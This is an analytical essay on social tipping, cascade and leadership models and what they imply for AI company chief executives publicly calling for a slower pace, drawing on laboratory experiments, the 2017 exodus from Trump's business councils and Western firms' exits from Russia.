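*The Dynamics of Informational Cascades* (Lohmann, 1994) studies 42 Monday demonstrations held in Leipzig in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. Lohmann treats them as an informational cascade, in which people act on what others' choices seem to reveal. In her account, the marches revealed how bad the regime was. Once everyone knew that, the regime was no longer viable, and the later demonstrations slowly died out because they had little left to reveal. In her theory, turnout has the most effect when it exceeds expectations, and moderates'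 participation has more effect than that of extremists, who would have come anyway.

In Kuran's account, a protester learns from a crowd mainly that other people are willing to oppose the regime, while in Lohmann's the protester learns something about the regime itself. The same distinction applies when an AI executive speaks out. Rivals who hear "I am worried too" learn about the speaker, while rivals who hear "our model did this in testing" learn about the danger. The second statement could change the mind of someone who had no hidden doubts.

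East Germany doesn't prove either account, because people were also reacting to a common shock. Tens of thousands left for the West through neighbouring countries that summer, and the exodus pushed many who stayed to protest. Even with the same thresholds, the cascade could also have ended on October 9 if the local leadership had chosen to shoot. Chronik der Wende's *The Fall of the Wall* recounts that hospitals had cleared wards and prepared extra blood, and that people feared a massacre like the one in Tiananmen Square. A pastor, three local party secretaries and the conductor Kurt Masur were among those who stepped in, and the leadership chose restraint.

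Earlier evidence that protesters respond to each other's turnout was largely correlational, according to *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*. The University of Cologne reports that left-wing activists were 5.8% more likely to join a demonstration when they expected a high turnout. That effect is small, but in a threshold model, a change in expected turnout should sway only people whose thresholds lie between the old number and the new one.

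### Tests in the laboratory

In laboratory groups, researchers can set the incentives and repeat the same situation. Damon Centola and colleagues (2018) used online groups to study how an arbitrary convention changes. Participants met in pairs and earned money when they gave a pictured face the same name. After each group had settled on a name, the researchers sent in a minority who pushed a different name and never gave way. The new name took over once that minority reached about a quarter of the group. Under standard economic theory, the change would have required 51%, according to Atlas of Science's *The 25 percent tipping point for social change*.

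A group can easily change its name for a face because nobody minds which name wins, but executives do mind which norm wins. In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) gave people a stake in the outcome. They put 1,020 students into 54 groups, nearly all of 20 people. In each round the computer paired the students at random, and each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so every group settled on it. But in each round, anyone who still preferred blue had a one-in-ten chance of being switched to earning more from green. After enough rounds, almost everyone would have gained if the whole group had moved to green.

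A penalty discouraged participants from switching from blue to green. Anyone who chose a different colour from their partner lost money, and the rarer their choice was, the more they lost, so the first people to choose green lost the most. Pluralistic ignorance can't explain why participants stayed with blue, because everybody knew how preferences were shifting.

The researchers calculated the share of the group that must have moved before even someone who expects to have no influence would gain by following:

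tipping threshold = 0.5 − 0.5 × (b / p)

Here b is the extra reward for the colour a person prefers, and p is the maximum penalty. If neither colour is better, b is zero and the threshold is half the group, which is the source of the 51% figure in standard theory. If b is 40% of p, the threshold is 30%.

Some people will move earlier because they believe their example will hasten the change. In the model, γ is the number of rounds by which a person expects their example to bring the change forward, and that person's threshold is 0.5 − 0.5 × (1 + γ) × (b / p). Anyone whose threshold is below zero is willing to go first. If the group's tipping threshold is 43%, going first makes sense only to someone who expects it to bring the change forward by more than six rounds. At 30%, one and a half rounds is enough. Given the beliefs the researchers estimated from their data, about one person in a hundred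 would be willing to go first at 43%, and over half would at 30%. The model therefore predicts that change is almost certain when the tipping threshold is below 35% and soon becomes very unlikely above it.

There were six groups in each of nine conditions:

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Groups that moved to green |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
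| Smaller penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll of preferences | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Groups of ten people | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups (96%) in the first four conditions. Most of those groups had thresholds well away from 35%, which made their outcomes the easiest to predict. In the last five conditions, the incentives to match others were the same as in the baseline, but 16 of the 30 groups moved to green. Andreoni and colleagues explain this by inferring that γ was higher in these groups, and more than four times its baseline value after the poll. The model therefore works very well when researchers know both the incentives and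 the beliefs, but nobody knows either with much precision for AI executives.

The share choosing green never exceeded 20% in any baseline group, although nearly everyone came to prefer it, according to VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*. Groups that set their own penalties did little better. People who wanted to stay with blue began by choosing high penalties. People who wanted change then raised theirs too, especially after suffering a large loss, to avoid the losses of a messy transition. Similarly, an executive who privately wants a slower pace might scold a colleague for bringing it up a month before a share sale.

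The poll and the public information helped because each person could see that others also expected change. VoxEU credits these two measures with change in ten groups out of twelve instead of nine. But faster news of what others were doing led to fewer attempts at change, probably because each pioneer quickly saw that nobody was following. AI executives get this kind of news within minutes, so a bold post that rivals ignore for a day may discourage the next person more than no post at all.

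Group size also matters when the group is only a handful of companies. Groups of ten tipped more often than groups of 20, but slowly and with so many mismatches that they earned less on average than groups in any other condition. *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy* (Efferson, 2021) concludes that even a change to a better norm can be harmful if it takes long enough. The people who switched first typically tolerated risk and disliked conformity, and most of them would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

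Efferson also doubts that every divided group has a tipping point. If two camps build their identities around opposite choices, each person who joins one camp can make the other choice more attractive to the rest. A company that recruits engineers by mocking its cautious rivals is in roughly this position, because when another lab becomes more cautious, the company can recruit by mocking that lab too.

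### Simulated groups of AI agents

*Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, August 2026) suggests that it would be unwise to simulate executives instead of studying students. The study used each of eight language models to run 100 invented disputes, such as one over a neighbourhood ban on petrol leaf blowers, in groups of 20 AI agents. In every group, 16 agents privately opposed the policy and wanted to fit in, while four supported it. After two rounds of discussion, one agent gave a scripted message admitting to serious concerns and asking whether anyone shared them.

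Most disputes did not produce a cascade, which YS defined as a rise of more than 30 percentage points in public opposition. Seven of the models produced one in 0% to 26% of disputes, and GPT-4o did so in 48%. Even without the instruction to fit in or a statement that others seemed to support the policy, at least half of the dissenting agents conformed on average, whichever model was used. The instruction therefore does not fully explain the conformity.

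YS concludes that simulations may make norms look more stable than they are in human societies. That may be right, but YS does not yet include a test of the same disputes with people. The famous human cascades are also a biased sample, because historians rarely write about dissenters whom nobody followed.

The stronger reason for distrust is that the results depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o produced a cascade about half the time, and Kimi-K2.7 never did. Advice drawn from the simulations could also be wrong. When the dissenting agent announced an anonymous poll in which 80% opposed the policy, GPT-4o's cascades fell to 25%, compared with 64% when the agent only hinted that several others agreed. But among Andreoni's students, a poll was one of the most effective ways to bring about change. The tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that the simulation is wrong about people, but anyone who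 used it to plan a campaign might drop one of the measures most likely to help.

### Can anyone know a threshold in advance?

Granovetter conceded that thresholds are hard to measure before people act. Inferring them afterward from the order in which people spoke gives only an upper limit. The third person to speak has a threshold of at most 2, but may have been willing to speak alone and just taken longer to write the post. If four executives speak out on the same day, their thresholds could be 0, 1, 2 and 3, or they could all be 0, which would mean that nobody influenced anyone.

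The model can fit any outcome if researchers choose the thresholds afterwards. For example, if three of eight executives speak, thresholds of 0, 1 and 2 for those three and above 3 for everyone else will reproduce the result. Such a fit isn't evidence for the model. Kuran's theory has a similar problem because it predicts that revolutions will continue to surprise people. An unexpected uprising supports the theory, but a long calm doesn't refute it, since the calm may conceal a latent bandwagon.

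The idea can still fail a test. Granovetter says that it loses its interest if most people have thresholds of 0% or 100%, because then they aren't reacting to each other. He also describes David Dozier's attempt to make predictions with the model, using records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Dozier used 18 villages to learn which women tended to adopt early or late, estimated thresholds for the women in the other five, and predicted how far adoption would spread there. The threshold model did far better than ordinary methods when the women's characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, and worse when they explained less. Some of those characteristics could only have been measured afterwards, which makes the result look better than it should. Dozier's method would be hard to apply to AI executives, because there are no comparable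 AI industries from which to estimate their thresholds.

A related objection in Slee's *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us* (2012) is that before an uprising, a nation that hides its anger looks exactly like a contented one, so writers are free to read their own opinions into other people's silence. Anyone who writes about AI executives is in serious danger of doing the same. But evidence of hidden opinion can exist beforehand, though sometimes only the people in charge have it. According to a footnote in *Now out of Never*, Communist Czechoslovakia polled its citizens and told the pollsters not to show the results even to friends.

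Slee also questions the assumption that speaking becomes safer as more people do it. Tiananmen Square did not become safer as the crowd grew, because a government that can ignore a small protest may feel forced to crush a large one. AI executives have a milder version of this problem, since several rivals calling for a slowdown together look more like a cartel than one calling for it alone. The models also leave out organisations, because they include only individuals and their thresholds. Yet the Los Angeles Times reported at the time that churches and peace groups started most of the East German demonstrations.

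### A few companies are not a crowd

Granovetter thought that threshold models might also be useful for small groups. In his basic model, everyone can see what everyone else is doing. That is nearly true of the people who run AI companies, but it was false in the Watts riots of 1965, which consisted of more than 1,850 separate incidents.

Change is harder to predict in small groups, however. In simulations by Andreoni and colleagues, chance had little effect on the likelihood of change in groups of ten or more. There are between five and ten leading AI developers, depending on which companies are considered leading, so chance could matter more among them.

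The model also fits public statements better than action. It requires that anyone who joins once enough others have done so will not want to leave as more join. Granovetter's counterexample is a diner who avoids both an empty restaurant and one with an hour's wait. Similarly, an AI company might slow development once half its rivals have, because it no longer fears falling behind, but be tempted to speed up again once nearly all have, because the last company still racing would win the most. The number of companies slowing down may then never settle.

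A simpler problem is that conditional promises can leave every company waiting for the others. Suppose four companies each sincerely say they will slow down if the other three do, so each has a threshold of 3. If all four slowed down together, none would have a reason to speed up again, but none will go first, however often their chief executives repeat the offer. They need either a way to slow down at the same time, such as a binding agreement or a law, or one company willing to lower its threshold to zero and two others willing to follow before the fourth does.

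## What a prominent leader's statement changes for the others

The threshold model is based on how many people have spoken, but it doesn't explain why one more speaker should matter. Suppose the head of a leading AI company says publicly that the industry should slow down. A rival chief executive may conclude that the danger is greater than she thought. She may also learn that a competitor shares her doubts, expect less trouble if she agrees, or decide that everyone is about to act and so she should too.

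One statement can have all four effects at once, but each leaves a different trace:

| Effect | What the statement supplies | What changes in the listener | What would show it at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Evidence about the risk | Her own view of the danger | Her private decisions change as well as her speeches |
| Peers' views | Evidence of what others privately think | Her estimate of how many agree | Her guesses about peers shift, but her own view doesn't |
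| Permission | Company for anyone who agrees | The penalty she expects | Critics treat later speakers more gently for the same words |
| Coordination | A plan that everyone knows everyone has heard | What she expects others to do next | Companies move together on the same terms, and a private message would not have worked |

A leader's reason for slowing their company down affects how long the slowdown is likely to last. A leader who now believes in the danger may keep the company slow after news coverage fades, while one who merely found it safer to agree could speed up again as soon as agreeing became awkward.

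### Information about the risk

In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices because those choices seem more informative than their own judgement. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) models people who decide one after another. Each person has some private evidence and sees what earlier people chose, but not their evidence.

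Suppose eight executives each test the same new type of AI model for a dangerous ability. Before the tests, this type of model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and each test gives the right answer 70% of the time. The executives then speak in turn, and each warns the public if she thinks it is more likely dangerous than safe. The first two executives' tests indicate danger, and the other six find nothing.

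| Executive | Own test | Chance of danger before own test | Chance after own test | Public position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Danger | 50% | 70% | Warns |
| 2 | Danger | 70% | 84% | Warns |
| 3 | Nothing | 75% | 57% | Warns |
| 4 to 8 | Nothing | 75% | 57% | Warns |

The third executive starts from 75%, not 84%, because she can't see the second executive's test. If that test had found nothing, the evidence would have been evenly balanced, and the second executive in the model would have tossed a coin to decide whether to warn. The third executive's own clean test lowers her estimate to 57%, which is still more than half. She would have warned whatever her test found, so the fourth executive learns nothing from her warning. Everyone after her is in the same position.

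All eight executives warn about the model, so a reporter could truthfully call the industry unanimous. But if they had published their test results instead of their conclusions, anyone could have calculated that the model had about a 3% chance of being dangerous. If two of the clean tests had come first, all eight executives would have called the model safe.

If each test is right with probability p, the chance that a cascade settles on the truth is

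p(p + 1) / [2(1 − p + p²)]

If each executive's own judgment is right 70% of the time, a cascade settles on the right choice 75% of the time, which is only slightly better than each executive deciding alone. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021), in *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, calculate that watching other people's choices gives people less than half the improvement they would get from seeing each other's evidence.

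A respected first speaker can make the group's judgement worse. If the first test is 71% accurate and all the others are 70% accurate, the second executive does best to ignore her own test, and so does everyone after her. The whole group is then right 71% of the time instead of 75%. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy from the Talmud, which says that the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted in reverse order of seniority. It also helps if the second executive overrates her own test and always follows it. The group's accuracy then rises to about 81%, because the others can tell what she found.

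These cascades break easily. Suppose that after three warnings, an outside evaluator publishes a clean result from a test no better than the executives' own. The shared estimate drops from 75% to 57%. The next executive with a clean test lowers her estimate to 36% and says she sees no danger. Agreement maintained by punishing dissent is much harder to break, so if all the executives in an industry agree and then change their minds over one modest piece of news, they were probably copying each other.

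The heads of AI companies are less likely to copy each other in this way than the decision-makers in the model, because they have a lot of evidence of their own and can publish test results or call each other. Legislators, reporters and customers have much less evidence. If the leaders of four labs issue the same warning, these audiences may count it as four pieces of evidence when it is closer to one or two.

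Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, added two habits to the model. People judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example (the availability heuristic), and they repeat popular views to avoid disapproval. The result can be an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible as more people talk about it, which leads still more people to talk about it. Even when only one person repeats the claim, the effect can be much the same as if a second person had endorsed it.

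Kuran and Sunstein's example of a neglected risk is collisions between cars and deer, which killed 100 people in the United States in 1996. The press wrote far more about industrial waste dumps, and they suggest that this is why Americans found the dumps more frightening. Nothing in the process checks whether a claim is true, so it can spread a false alarm or force a government to face a real problem that people had long been too timid or too bored to discuss. Campaigners of all kinds use it. For instance, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise a few enormous damages awards, and environmental groups publicise Chernobyl.

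Listeners discount speakers who have something to gain. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a spokesman for chemical manufacturers releasing reassuring data about a polluted neighbourhood, which makes people suspect a cover-up. By the same logic, an AI executive's warning should carry more weight than a reassurance, at least with listeners who don't think the warning is marketing.

They also point out that a cascade requires people who differ in how readily they respond. If everyone reacted identically to the news, the result would be "a sudden collective shift by independent actors". Staggered statements are therefore slightly better evidence of a cascade than simultaneous ones, though people responding independently to the same event may also take different amounts of time to write.

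### What peers privately think

A statement can change what people believe about each other without changing their view of the issue. *From Extreme to Mainstream* (Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin, 2020) used an election result to separate these two effects.

Between August and October 2018, the researchers recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh metropolitan area and gave each of them three facts about local history and politics. For a random half, one fact was that Donald Trump had won the metropolitan area in 2016, and for the rest, it was that Hillary Clinton had won the county that contains the city. Both facts were true, but they gave different impressions of the neighbours.

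The researchers then offered each participant a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, a group that wants much less legal and illegal immigration. The donation cost the participant nothing. To show the group's position, the researchers quoted its founder's view that American culture needs a clear "European-American majority".

They also randomised privacy. All participants knew that the results would go on a website open to others from the area. The researchers promised half of them that only percentages would appear, and let the other half think that their names might appear beside their decisions. (The researchers never had the names.)

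| Fact given | Donated in private | Donated in public |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton won the county | 30% | 20% |
| Trump won the metropolitan area | 31% | 33% |

The prospect of an audience cut donations by ten percentage points among people who heard about Clinton's win, but made no significant difference among people who heard about Trump's. The news about Trump raised public donations by 13 points and left private ones almost unchanged. It made people who were already hostile to immigration more willing to let their neighbours know, but it did not make people more hostile, as far as the experiment could detect.

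The participants' guesses about their neighbours fit this explanation. On average, those who heard about Clinton thought 42.6% of Pittsburgh voters would agree with the founder's statement, and those who heard about Trump thought 50.1% would. Bursztyn and colleagues estimate that each extra point in this guess raised public donations by 2.3 points and had no effect on private donations. But they asked for the guesses after the donation, so some people may have exaggerated their neighbours' hostility to justify what they had just done.

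The Pittsburgh results can't show whether the news about Trump freed people or the news about Clinton silenced them. An earlier experiment, from around the 2016 election, points to the first explanation. Before the election, people who received no news about Trump's popularity donated less when a surveyor would see their decision, and this gap disappeared in the week after Trump won.

A chief executive has more at stake than a survey participant with a dollar to gain and an audience of strangers. An election is also a much better source of information about private opinion than a speech, because it adds up the secret choices of everyone who voted. An executive's statement reveals only one person's view, and that person knows it is public. But one statement is more informative when there are few leading companies. If there are four lab leaders, each has only three peers, so one sincere statement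 tells each of the others what a third of their peers think.

A norm of tolerance weakened in Pittsburgh, and a norm of caution could weaken in the same way. An executive who has always thought that safety testing takes too long may start saying so after learning that two rivals agree.

### A smaller penalty for agreeing

People also speak more freely if they expect a milder punishment. Bursztyn and colleagues studied the people who punish in a second experiment in November 2018. They recruited 1,830 Democrats and matched each with someone from the Pittsburgh study who had donated to the anti-immigration group. Each Democrat received $2 and could anonymously share any part of it with the donor.

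The Democrats knew whether the donor had expected privacy or publicity, and whether Trump or Clinton had won the donor's area. They did not know that the area was Pittsburgh, or that the donor had received a dollar for donating.

| Who won the donor's area | How the donor gave | Average amount shared | Shared nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | In private | $0.78 | 18% |
| Clinton | In public | $0.81 | 21% |
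| Trump | In private | $0.78 | 22% |
| Trump | In public | $0.88 | 8% |

Only people who had donated in public where Trump had won received gentler treatment. Bursztyn and colleagues explain that such a donor might have been trying to please the neighbours, so the donation is weaker evidence of what he really thinks. That explanation doesn't apply to a donor who acted in private, or in public where Clinton had won.

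The average amounts differ by only seven to ten cents, and the seven-cent gap between the two groups of public donors just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The drop in the share of people who gave nothing is much clearer. The median gift was a dollar in all four groups, so popularity seems mainly to have persuaded some people to give something instead of nothing.

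If three lab leaders have called for a slower pace, a fourth who joins them may be sincere or may only be following the others. Critics can't tell which, so they judge the fourth less harshly than the first. The same uncertainty means the statement reveals little about the fourth leader's private view.

How much a statement protects other speakers also depends on who makes it. *How Mainstream Politicians Erode Norms* (Valentim, Dinas and Ziblatt, 2025) compared anti-immigrant statements by mainstream politicians with similar statements by radical-right politicians, and found that the mainstream politicians' statements weakened norms of tolerance more. If this finding carries over to AI, a call for caution should protect other speakers more when it comes from a company known for moving fast than from one known for caution.

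### A point to coordinate on

Like the students who kept choosing blue, a group can stay stuck even when its members know what the others want. *Social Change and the Conformity Trap* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2017) calls this a conformity trap. To get out, the group needs a reason for everyone to expect change at the same time.

Acemoglu and Jackson, in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms* (2011; journal version 2015), worked out when a highly visible act can provide that reason. In their model, players take turns choosing whether to cooperate. Each chooses once and deals with both the player before and the player after. Two cooperators gain β each, someone who cooperates alone loses α, and someone who doesn't cooperate gets nothing.

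Players usually get only a blurred impression of what the previous player did. But a few players are prominent, which means that everyone who comes later sees exactly what they chose. A few others always cooperate, or never do, whatever the circumstances. Everyone else cooperates if

(1 − λ) × (chance that the previous player cooperated) + λ × (chance that the next one will) ≥ α / (α + β)

where λ is the weight that a player gives to the next player.

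Suppose AI companies release models in turn, and each can be careful or fast. Two careful companies gain 2 each, while a company that is careful alone loses 3. Each company gives equal weight to the one before it and the one after it. With these payoffs, a company chooses care only if the chances that those two are careful average at least 60%. The industry's habit is speed, and 5% of companies will be fast no matter what.

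An ordinary company can't easily show how carefully it tested its model. If it thinks its care has only a 30% chance of leading the next company to be careful, it must be 90% sure that the previous company was careful before it will be careful too. In a fast industry, it will almost never be that sure. A prominent company knows that everyone will see its choice and that the next company will follow unless it is one of the 5% that won't. With a 95% chance of a careful response, it needs only a 25% chance that the previous company was careful. Fairly slight evidence is therefore enough for it to go first, which changes the norm.

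When the loss from being careful alone is too large, an industry's history of rushing keeps even a prominent company from changing course. If that loss rises from 3 to 20, the combined chance must reach 91%. Even the prominent company must then be 87% sure that its predecessor was careful, and it has no grounds for such confidence in an industry where nearly everyone rushes. It keeps rushing, although all the companies would be better off if they were careful together.

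A leader's act has more effect when everyone sees it than when only the next player does. The next player also has to deal with the player after them, who may not cooperate without having seen the original act. In AI, a private assurance to one rival would therefore achieve less than a public act, because the rival couldn't count on anyone else having heard it.

The new norm may also weaken over time. Acemoglu and Jackson show that when a player stands to lose a moderately large amount by cooperating alone, cooperation becomes less likely with each step away from the last act that everyone saw. The first player after a prominent cooperator feels safe cooperating, but the next sees only an imprecise signal of what that first player did, and the one after that must also allow for the possibility that someone misread an earlier signal. An industry in this position would need new public acts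 of restraint from time to time.

Prominent people can also start bad norms. In a VoxEU summary, Acemoglu and Jackson describe how one visible act of corruption can make dishonesty more common even among people it did not directly affect, because they expect that others have followed its example.

In the model, prominent players who weigh their options sometimes break a bad norm on purpose, but a good norm ends only when a prominent player who never cooperates appears. This encouraging result depends on the assumption that nobody gains by failing to cooperate with a partner who cooperates. If the last AI company still racing wins the most customers, a prominent company may have strong reason to break a norm of restraint. The last prominent act also influences behaviour more when each generation has more players. A habit of speed should therefore be easier to change among five companies than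 among five hundred, but the effect of a visible act of restraint should also fade sooner.

*The power of leadership in changing social norms in heterogeneous societies* (Galeotti, Krutaj and Villeval, 2026) reports a large laboratory test of leadership, modelled on the experiment in which students chose between blue and green. The new experiment varied how fast people's preferences changed and gave some groups a leader whose preferences were also changing.

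In groups without leaders, a minority whose preferences changed quickly could not overturn the old norm. When the fast-changing people were a majority, most groups did change, but members lost a lot of money in the process. Groups with leaders moved to the better norm in both cases and lost less money. When they moved depended on whether leaders followed their own preferences or those of most members. In a follow-up experiment, leaders paid more attention to the majority when members could talk to each other.

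The experimenters appointed these leaders, but the AI industry has no appointed leader. Any chief executive who claims the role has to persuade competitors who want it themselves. For now, the industry is more like the groups without a leader, in which a fast-changing minority failed.

Outside the laboratory, Boudreau, Macchiavello and colleagues (2025), in *Leaders in Social Movements*, found that union leaders in Myanmar helped workers agree and act together. But workers in a union want the same thing from the same employers, while AI companies compete for customers. The groups in Galeotti's experiment weren't rivals either. Heine and Riedl, in *Let's (not) escalate this! Leadership and communication in a group contest*, did have groups with leaders compete, and they note that little is known about what leaders do in such contests.

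### Cheap and costly statements

Bikhchandani and colleagues let the people in their cascade model see only what others did, partly because "actions speak louder than words". To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that half of all AI executives would accept lower profits for the sake of safety. All of these sincere executives would sign a public statement in favour of caution, but so would 80% of the others, because signing requires no sacrifice. A signature then raises the chance that an executive is sincere from 50% to only 56%. If 40% of the sincere executives but only 5% of the others would delay a finished model by three months, a delay raises that chance from 50% to 89%.

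A leader's statement can make it safer for other executives to agree publicly, even if it doesn't commit the leader to anything. An executive who wants to endorse a slower pace can point to a rival who has already done so, whether or not the rival meant it. Such a statement is much less useful for persuading others to take a risk. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, the prominent player leads by cooperating and accepting the possible loss, not by announcing that cooperation would be a good idea.

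Talk is also less useful for coordinating future action. *Time Lag and Communication in Changing Unpopular Norms* (Gërxhani and Bruggeman, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment in which a norm changed only some time after people had given their support. The delay made people stick with a norm they disliked. Talking seemed to help them coordinate on what to do now, but not on what to do later. A chief executive who promises to slow down next year if others do is asking rivals to coordinate on later action. If the executive instead holds back a model that is ready today, rivals can see that and respond at once.

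## How business leaders in other industries have moved together

Resigning from a public post requires a sacrifice that every rival can see. On Monday, August 14, 2017, Kenneth Frazier, chief executive of the drug company Merck, resigned from President Donald Trump's manufacturing council. By Wednesday afternoon Trump had dissolved that council and a second one. Executives have also moved together on a larger scale. Hundreds of companies announced in 2022 that they were pulling back from Russia. Nearly 150 banks joined a climate alliance, which closed within a year of the first big departures. Most large American companies adopted the language of diversity programmes and later removed it.

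In each case the executives were watching one another, but an outside event was also pushing many of them to act at the same time. The order in which they moved helps to distinguish copying from a shared reaction to that event, though seldom completely.

### The advisory councils of 2017

*To Advocate or Not to Advocate* (Bedendo and Siming, 2021) lists 46 members of Trump's two business councils, the Strategic and Policy Forum and the American Manufacturing Council. Three chief executives left early. Travis Kalanick of Uber resigned in February 2017 over the ban on immigration from several mostly Muslim countries. Bob Iger of Disney and Elon Musk of Tesla resigned on June 1, when Trump withdrew from the Paris climate agreement. Nobody followed them; most of the others disagreed with Trump about Paris but argued that a seat on a council gave them some influence (Shen, 2017, *Stephen Schwarzman*).

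On August 12, a white supremacist rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, ended in violence, and a counter-protester died. Bedendo and Siming, GBH (2017) and Fortune's *How America’s Most Prominent CEOs Decided to Ditch President Trump* (2017) give the dates and times of what followed:

| Time | What Trump did | Who left |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday, August 12 | Blamed "many sides" | Nobody |
| Monday, August 14 | Attacked Frazier over drug prices, and condemned white supremacists | Frazier; late in the evening, Kevin Plank (Under Armour) and Brian Krzanich (Intel) |
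| Tuesday morning | Called those who had quit "grandstanders" | Scott Paul (Alliance for American Manufacturing) |
| Tuesday afternoon | Blamed "both sides" | Richard Trumka and Thea Lee (the AFL-CIO, a union federation) |
| Wednesday, August 16 | Ended both councils at 1:14 p.m. | In the morning, Denise Morrison (Campbell Soup), Inge Thulin (3M) and Wendell Weeks (Corning) |

Frazier left without waiting for other executives to join him. Axios' *Merck CEO* (2018) recounts that he later said he had acted on his conscience and that people would have taken silence as a tacit endorsement. Trump's attack on him then pushed other executives in opposite directions. One chief executive told a New York Times reporter, "I'm not sticking my head up," which Sonnenfeld and Cianciolo's *Ken Frazier* (2017) quotes as a sign of how exposed each executive felt. Krzanich, by contrast, said that Frazier's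 departure triggered his own, and that he did not want to be part of something that let a person like Frazier be bullied, according to Shen's *Donald Trump's Tweets Triggered Intel CEO's Exit From Business Council* (2017).

The timing of Krzanich's resignation supports this explanation, although he gave it three months later, when having left early looked good. By Monday evening Trump had condemned the white supremacists, so the original grievance was weaker than on Saturday, when nobody resigned. But Frazier had since resigned, and Trump had punished him for it.

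Trump's remarks, a shock common to all the companies, explain the next departures better than Frazier's example does. Jeffrey Immelt, the chairman of General Electric, said on Monday that he would stay, and Alex Gorsky of Johnson & Johnson said the same before Trump's news conference on Tuesday. Frazier's example alone hadn't moved them, but both companies reversed themselves after Trump blamed "both sides". Peers may also have influenced General Electric, whose leaders talked to other companies about disbanding the councils.

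The Strategic and Policy Forum ended in a different way. Its members spent Tuesday night and Wednesday morning telephoning each other and their chairman, Stephen Schwarzman of the investment firm Blackstone. By the time of a conference call at 11:30 a.m., several had decided to quit unless the group dissolved, and the members agreed on the call to disband. Trump announced the end of both councils within minutes of that news, according to Axios' *Rejected by CEOs, Trump abruptly shutters two business groups*. Only nine people had publicly resigned over Charlottesville by then. Most members never had to decide whether to do the same, because a private call let the forum's members act together. Rivals in one industry can't so easily arrange a call to discuss slowing down their products.

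The financial effect of leaving the councils is uncertain. Schwarzman said that unhappy shareholders had pressed chief executives to cut their ties to Trump, but share prices fell when executives resigned. Bedendo and Siming studied seven companies whose heads resigned, including Disney and Tesla, and compared each share price with a prediction based on the wider market. On the day of the resignation, the seven fell by an average of 0.8% relative to that prediction, a combined loss of about $4.5 billion. Over two days the average fall was 0.6%, which was no longer statistically significant in most of their tests. Companies whose leaders had stayed gained 0.4% on the day the councils ended. The shareholders who complain may not be the ones who trade, and with only seven companies, one unrelated piece of bad news could move the average.

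Bedendo and Siming also looked at a letter in which 30 chief executives urged Trump to stay in the Paris agreement, and found no measurable reaction from investors. The joint letter didn't put anyone's access to the White House at risk, so signing it carried little risk, as does signing a statement about AI. The people who did resign tended to have politics further from Trump's, and their companies' rules made them harder to dismiss. By the same logic, an AI founder whom the board can't easily remove is freer to speak first.

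The break with Trump was short. On March 6, 2019, less than nineteen months later, Trump met with a new board of business leaders and officials at the White House. The American Workforce Policy Advisory Board's *Formal Meeting Minutes* (2019) record that Ginni Rometty of IBM and Marillyn Hewson of Lockheed Martin attended. Doug McMillon of Walmart was a member but absent. All three had sat on the dissolved councils, and Rometty had been among those who pushed the forum to make a bold statement. The new board dealt with job training, and none of the three had promised never to advise Trump again. Still, executives evidently risked much less by being seen with him than they had in August 2017.

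### Leaving Russia

Russia invaded Ukraine on February 24, 2022. Within days, Yale's Chief Executive Leadership Institute, which later polled chief executives about AI and extinction, began publishing a list of companies pulling back from Russia. It graded companies from A, for a clean break, to F, and *It Pays For Companies To Leave Russia* (2022) credits the list with helping to spur the exodus. *Western Employees Are Playing a Role in Companies’ Exit from Russia* (Kreft and Mafi-Kreft, 2022) reports that by April 27 more than 750 multinationals had said they were curtailing, suspending or cutting ties. That was more than three times as many as left South Africa over apartheid in the 1980s. After a year, the Yale count exceeded 1,000.

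Far fewer companies had divested. Evenett and Pisani (2023), in *Less than Nine Percent of Western Firms Have Divested from Russia*, tracked the Russian subsidiaries of companies from the European Union and G7 countries. When the war began, 1,404 such companies owned 2,405 subsidiaries in Russia, according to the University of St. Gallen (2023). By the end of November 2022, about 120 of them, or 8.5%, had divested at least one. The rate barely changed in the last quarter of the year.

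The two teams clashed publicly over these figures, as Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Two scientific groups clash over methodology behind exodus of Western companies* (2023) describes. Much of the gap arises because one team counted companies that had curtailed operations and the other counted companies that had divested. A coffee chain that closes all its Russian cafés but keeps the local company because it can't find a buyer has curtailed operations but has not divested. The samples also differed, since Yale followed large, well-known multinationals, while Evenett and Pisani started with every Western company for which they could find a Russian subsidiary.

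Yale's list includes companies that only scaled back in Russia, and the Swiss figure leaves out companies that stopped trading there but still own something, so neither number is the share of Western companies that stopped doing business there. In an article for The Edge Malaysia (2023), Evenett and Pisani put the defensible range for divestment at 5% to 13%. Of 169 Japanese subsidiaries, 34% had either left completely or halted business by April 2023, according to the Kyiv School of Economics, which shows how much the share depends on the definition.

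Some companies had good reasons for being slow to leave Russia. The Financial Times' *Picking sides proves too hard for CEOs in a fragmenting world* reports that those that tried to sell found few buyers and had to accept huge discounts, and that the Russian authorities stopped them from taking their money out. Some sellers kept the right to buy the business back, so even a completed sale might not be permanent.

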